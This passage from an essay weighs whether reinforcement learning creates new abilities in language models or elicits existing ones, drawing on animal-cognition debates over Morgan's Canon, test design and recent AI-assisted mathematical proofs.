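| Accuracy on long problems | Can stay far below the product of the single-step accuracies until the model practices combining | Close to that product, before and after training |
| Sampling the earlier model | Finds solutions much less often than the product implies | Finds solutions about as often as the product implies |
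| Practice in combining | Also helps with other operations the model knows | Helps only where single steps improve |

Each view is right about some of the experiments. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accuracy on long problems closely followed the product of the step accuracies, which supports the second view, although the team speaks of new capabilities. Yuan and colleagues' model fell far short of the product until it practiced on pairs. Practice on strings also helped it with Countdown, where it had learned the basic operations but never trained on combining them. It reached 35% on puzzles with three numbers, well above versions without the string practice. Better single steps can't easily explain that gain, because string functions and arithmetic share no steps.

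Even this result is less striking than the pigeons' in one respect. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model thousands of times for combining functions, whereas the birds had never been rewarded for combining their skills. Only the particular functions and the greater depth of combination were new to the model.

Longer problems also don't always require new combinations of skills. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, point out that researchers often confuse composing skills with handling longer problems. They separate the two on Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree and tracking success for each tree shape. Zhang and colleagues' problems with 15 to 20 operations may only require repeating the same procedure more times, so the gain on them could come from better composition or from better handling of length.

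The same reasoning could apply to self-correction, which requires at least two skills, noticing an error and finding a better answer. Suppose a model notices 40% of its errors when asked to check, and solves half of the problems it got wrong when it tries them again. If the two skills are independent, it should be able to correct about 20% of its wrong answers. If it corrects only 1% unprompted before reinforcement learning and 20% afterward, while both skills stay the same, training has taught it to combine them. If the skills also improved, researchers would have to work out how much of the rise those improvements explain.

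## Whether the simpler explanation should be the default

Many reinforcement learning results have two possible explanations. For example, a model trained with ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved. Either training created a new ability, or the starting model failed by chance. Researchers have to decide whether to favor the simpler explanation until they have better evidence. Animal psychologists have argued about this for over a century, mostly in debates over a rule called Morgan's Canon.

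In 1894, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule that researchers may not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. For example, a dog that opens a latched gate with its nose may have found the movement by trial and error, even if it seems to understand the latch. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan’s Canon*, explains that researchers value the rule mainly as protection against the human tendency to see sophisticated thought in animals, as people did with the horse Clever Hans.

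As an argument, the rule has three premises:

1. Both explanations fit the data.
2. One of them relies on a lower process than the other.
3. When two explanations fit equally well, researchers should prefer the one that relies on the lower process.

For language models, the supposedly lower explanation is usually that training made an existing behavior more likely, and the higher one is that training created the behavior.

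### Whether both explanations fit

Two explanations often fit the evidence equally well only because nobody has run a test that would distinguish them. Heyes (2012) gives an example in *Simple minds*. Researchers let six chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colors. One color brought food only to the chooser, and the other also brought food to a partner next door. The chimpanzees picked the color that fed both more often when a partner was present and chose at random when the partner was absent. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

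Heyes pointed out that the food was banana wrapped in noisy paper. The chimpanzees may have come to like the rustling because it came just before the banana, and choosing the generous token produced the sound twice. With no partner there was no second rustle, so this explanation also fits the results. Using silent wrapping, or playing a recorded rustle with no partner present, could distinguish between the two explanations.

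A simple explanation and a more complex one can remain tied even after many experiments. Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* describes two computer models of birds that hide food. One replays stored memories of earlier searches. The other only adjusts its preference for each hiding place after a success or failure. Both can account for the results of 28 experiments.

A rival explanation must also be specific enough to test. Fitzpatrick uses the term "armchair denialism" for rejecting a higher explanation in favor of a lower one merely because someone can imagine the lower one. Saying "the base model could probably do that already" is an example. Researchers could test a more specific version, such as the claim that the base model does it in at least one response in 500 with a given prompt.

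### What makes one process lower than another

Defenders of the rule often say that lower processes are simpler, but Voudouris lists nine definitions of simplicity in animal psychology, several of which contradict each other. One debate was about two sightings of a puffin apparently scratching itself with a stick. Some thought it simpler to suppose the bird was playing and scratched itself by accident, since many birds play with objects and few use tools. Others thought tool use was simpler, because puffins already handle materials skillfully when they build nests.

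Morgan thought his rule went against simplicity, since the simplest way to explain an animal's behavior is often to explain it the way we explain our own. Fitzpatrick adds an argument from Elliott Sober and Frans de Waal that if humans and chimpanzees behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that one higher mechanism evolved in their common ancestor than that two different mechanisms evolved separately.

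The same problem arises with language models.

| Meaning of "simpler" | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|
| Fewer kinds of process | Neither, because both rely on the same updates to the weights |
| Smaller change to the model | Training made the behavior more likely |
| Fewer assumptions about the model's past | Training created the behavior, because the alternative requires that the base model had already learned it |

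Two researchers can both follow Morgan's Canon here and reach opposite conclusions. One who is cautious about crediting the base model will assume that it lacks self-correction until somebody demonstrates it. If the trained model then corrects itself, this researcher will conclude that training created the ability. The other, cautious about crediting training, will assume that the base model had the ability all along.

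### Whether the lower process deserves preference

Fitzpatrick distinguishes several versions of the rule. Under one, researchers should accept the lower explanation whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Crystal and Foote took this position on animal metacognition, arguing that the burden of proof favors the simpler process. Under a weaker version, researchers need only withhold belief in the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower ones.

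Fitzpatrick's objection to the first version is hard to answer. If the evidence favors neither explanation, a researcher can stay neutral. A tendency to overrate animals is a reason for care, but it isn't evidence for the lower explanation. He objects to the weaker version because it discourages only higher explanations, although twentieth-century psychologists also accepted lower ones without enough evidence. Under the symmetrical rule he proposes, which he calls Evidentialism, researchers should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence gives them reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

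Fitzpatrick also argues that the first version can discourage good research. Karl von Frisch took decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing. Throughout that time, he could have settled for a lower explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted that explanation at the start. The example shows the danger of closing a question early, but a researcher could provisionally favor the scent explanation and still test the other.

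Another defense of the rule treats the lower explanation as a null hypothesis, which researchers keep until they have data to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes objections from Andrews and Huss and from Bausman and Halina. A statistical null hypothesis is that a variable made no difference, and it has special status because the experiment's design lets researchers calculate how large a difference chance would produce. An explanation based on associative learning is a substantial claim about how an animal's mind works, so it needs its own evidence.

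Simpler explanations in research on language models can be statistical nulls or positive claims. "Correct rewards work no better than random ones" is a null, and repeated training runs show how much scores vary by chance. "The base model already had this ability" is a positive claim, and failing to refute it doesn't confirm it.

Some researchers defend the preference by arguing that lower processes are more common in nature. Irina Meketa replies that this reasoning can be circular. If researchers credit associative learning whenever the evidence is inconclusive, it will look more common than their evidence shows, and they may then use that apparent frequency to justify crediting it again.

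Suppose researchers study 100 behaviors in language models, and their experiments settle only 20 cases, with ten behaviors already present in the base model and ten new. If the researchers count the other 80 as elicitation by default, they will report that 90% of the behaviors already existed in the base model. The next researcher may take that 90% as a reason to classify another unclear case as elicitation, although the settled cases were evenly split.

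### A contender with a head start

Heyes argues that associative learning is a serious candidate explanation for any intelligent behavior, because experiments have found it in every major group of vertebrates and in some insects, molluscs and flatworms. It also contributes to human decision-making. But she argues that researchers should not assume it is the right explanation, and should favor it only if it makes better predictions than the alternatives. When two explanations both fit the evidence, researchers should work out where their predictions differ and test those predictions.

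This is compatible with favoring one explanation from the start because of what researchers already know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitzpatrick and Goodrich think Morgan wanted the explanation that best agreed with observations and background knowledge, and that he expected higher faculties to be rarer because they evolve from lower ones. Heyes notes, following Sober, that Morgan's account of evolution didn't support his rule. Favoring an explanation because of background knowledge is still reasonable. Fitzpatrick himself accepts that thinking about one's own thoughts is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's brain.

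For language models, "training made it more likely" is often the better-supported explanation, mainly because of what is known about the training method rather than because the explanation is simpler. RLVR can reward only responses that the model already writes, and many base models write reflective passages without it. This is good reason to expect that training made a short behavior, such as writing "wait", more frequent. The reason is weaker for a long solution that combines many steps, because thousands of small updates can add up to something the base model would practically never produce. Whether a behavior counts as existing also depends on how many tries the base model gets.

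A calculation with invented numbers shows how a head start differs from a default. Suppose a researcher thinks that elicitation is four times as likely as creation. She then samples the base model 256 times and never sees the behavior. She had judged this result 10% likely if the base model had the ability and 90% likely if it didn't. Her new odds are

4 × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.44

Creation is now more than twice as likely as elicitation. If the result had been equally likely under both explanations, the odds would have stayed at four to one in favor of elicitation. She would then have favored elicitation because of what she knew about the training method, even though it would look as if she were following Morgan's Canon.

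The most useful simpler explanations don't need to be favored at the start, because each makes a prediction that could prove false. If the training formula lengthens answers, the growth should shrink when researchers correct the formula. If contamination explains a high score, the advantage should disappear on newer problems. If a bad prompt hid the base model's ability, a better prompt should reveal it. Experiments have supported each of these explanations for some models and shown its limits for others.

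Voudouris uses simplicity earlier, when researchers are coming up with rival explanations. Asking how a less sophisticated process could produce the same behavior is a good way to find them, even if the notion of "less sophisticated" is rough. Researchers should then use evidence to choose among the explanations.

### Failures that come from the test

A rule that guards only against giving too much credit doesn't help when a test hides real ability. Voudouris and colleagues describe early experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. The dogs searched badly, but later work showed that the container distracted them. In tests without this distraction, they kept track of hidden objects.

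Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers make the same mistake with language models. They distinguish three kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail:

- *Extra demands of the task.* Hu and Frank tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences than when they asked the model which was better English. Answering the question requires a further skill that has nothing to do with preferring the correct verb.
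- *Too little computation.* One experimental model refines an internal state several times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it favored "jars", but after more rounds it favored "glow sticks".
- *Interference.* Small networks trained on a form of addition can learn a general method and still fail on new problems, because memorized answers continue to interfere with it.

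This defense of a model can go too far, because a defender can call almost any obstacle an extra demand. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles in which models did badly when researchers scrambled the alphabet. The models' defenders blamed poor counting, since solving the puzzles requires tracking positions in the new alphabet. Others saw the drop as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. A claim of hidden ability also needs testing, so researchers should remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the model succeeds.

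A flawed test can make reinforcement learning look more or less effective than it was, depending on which model it handicaps. An unsuitable prompt template lowers the base model's score, which makes the gain from training look larger than it is, while a tight token limit can hide what the trained model has gained.

Researchers can also underrate a model by requiring it to work as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method.

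Cameron Buckner similarly complains that people judge animals by an inflated idea of human thinking. By that standard, a model's reflection looks poor because it often leaves the answer unchanged or makes it worse, but students who reconsider an exam answer sometimes make it worse too. A fair comparison would give people the same problems and count how often reconsidering improves their answers.

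### The cost of each mistake

A researcher who demands stronger evidence will make fewer false claims but miss more real abilities. The right balance depends partly on the consequences of each mistake. Jonathan Birch argues that scientists who advise on animal welfare should consider these consequences. He proposed treating a whole order of animals as sentient if at least one species in it shows one credible sign of sentience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one critic found this standard too weak and another found it too strong, so agreeing that consequences matter doesn't settle how much evidence to require.

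The same reasoning applies to decisions about training. Suppose a developer can pay $1 million for a longer training run that may create an ability worth $5 million. The developer loses $1 million if the run fails, and misses $4 million in profit by skipping a run that would have succeeded. The run is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the developer can reasonably pay for it while thinking that it will probably fail.

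In safety testing, the more dangerous mistake may be to underestimate the base model. If a developer wrongly believes that reinforcement learning created a harmful ability, it may consider the base model safe to release, and anyone who found the right prompt could then bring the ability out. The potential harm is a reason to test the base model more thoroughly and to act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the ability more likely to exist.

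### Proofs that nobody had written before

AI proofs of open problems are a hard case for anyone who prefers the simpler explanation. The obvious simpler explanation is recall, and it has been correct before. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Doocs recounts that the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

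In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős (OpenAI, 2026). Recall can't explain this result, because most specialists had believed the conjecture and there was no published disproof to recall. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The model used established tools from algebraic number theory, but it applied them to a problem where their usefulness surprised experts.

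OpenAI disclosed some of the method. The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by outside mathematicians who checked and simplified the argument, adds that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". People then used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to improve the exposition.

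This makes elaborate search an unlikely explanation for the original proof, but it doesn't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare the model with its version before reinforcement learning. "One shot" also doesn't indicate how many attempts failed, and OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

A later experiment suggests that search can also lead to the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the problem to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, in a multi-agent system that carried partial results and objections from round to round. Over 15 rounds, the system arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have affected how they posed the problem. The experiment also doesn't show how much the search added, because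 that would require a comparison with a single attempt by the same model.

Search was more prominent in a result Anthropic published in August 2026 on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, writing 31 million tokens over the whole effort.

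*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) describes how the result was discovered. Agents had to test their ideas on similar functions for which the Riemann hypothesis is false, since an argument that worked equally well there had to be wrong. One agent, working on a different question, noticed an argument that seemed to cover half the zeros. Three reviewers then independently checked it for different flaws, and another agent later improved the result to two thirds.

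The checking evidently mattered, but separate copies of the model did most of it, so it isn't evidence of self-correction within a single response. Anthropic also published an annotated transcript, but it omits the model's private reasoning and gives only the length of each silent interval. Outsiders therefore can't count the reasoning shifts or see whether they helped.

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited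 Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so a person shares the credit.

These proofs rule out the idea that language models only repeat answers they have seen. They are much weaker evidence about which part of a model's development made them possible. To find out, a company would have to give the same problem and the same number of tokens to the model before and after reinforcement learning, and test each version with and without the same search system. If the base model also found the proof with the search system, reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for it. If only the model trained with reinforcement learning found it, and did so in repeated runs, reinforcement learning would deserve a large share of the credit, even if the model had learned every technique in the proof during pretraining.
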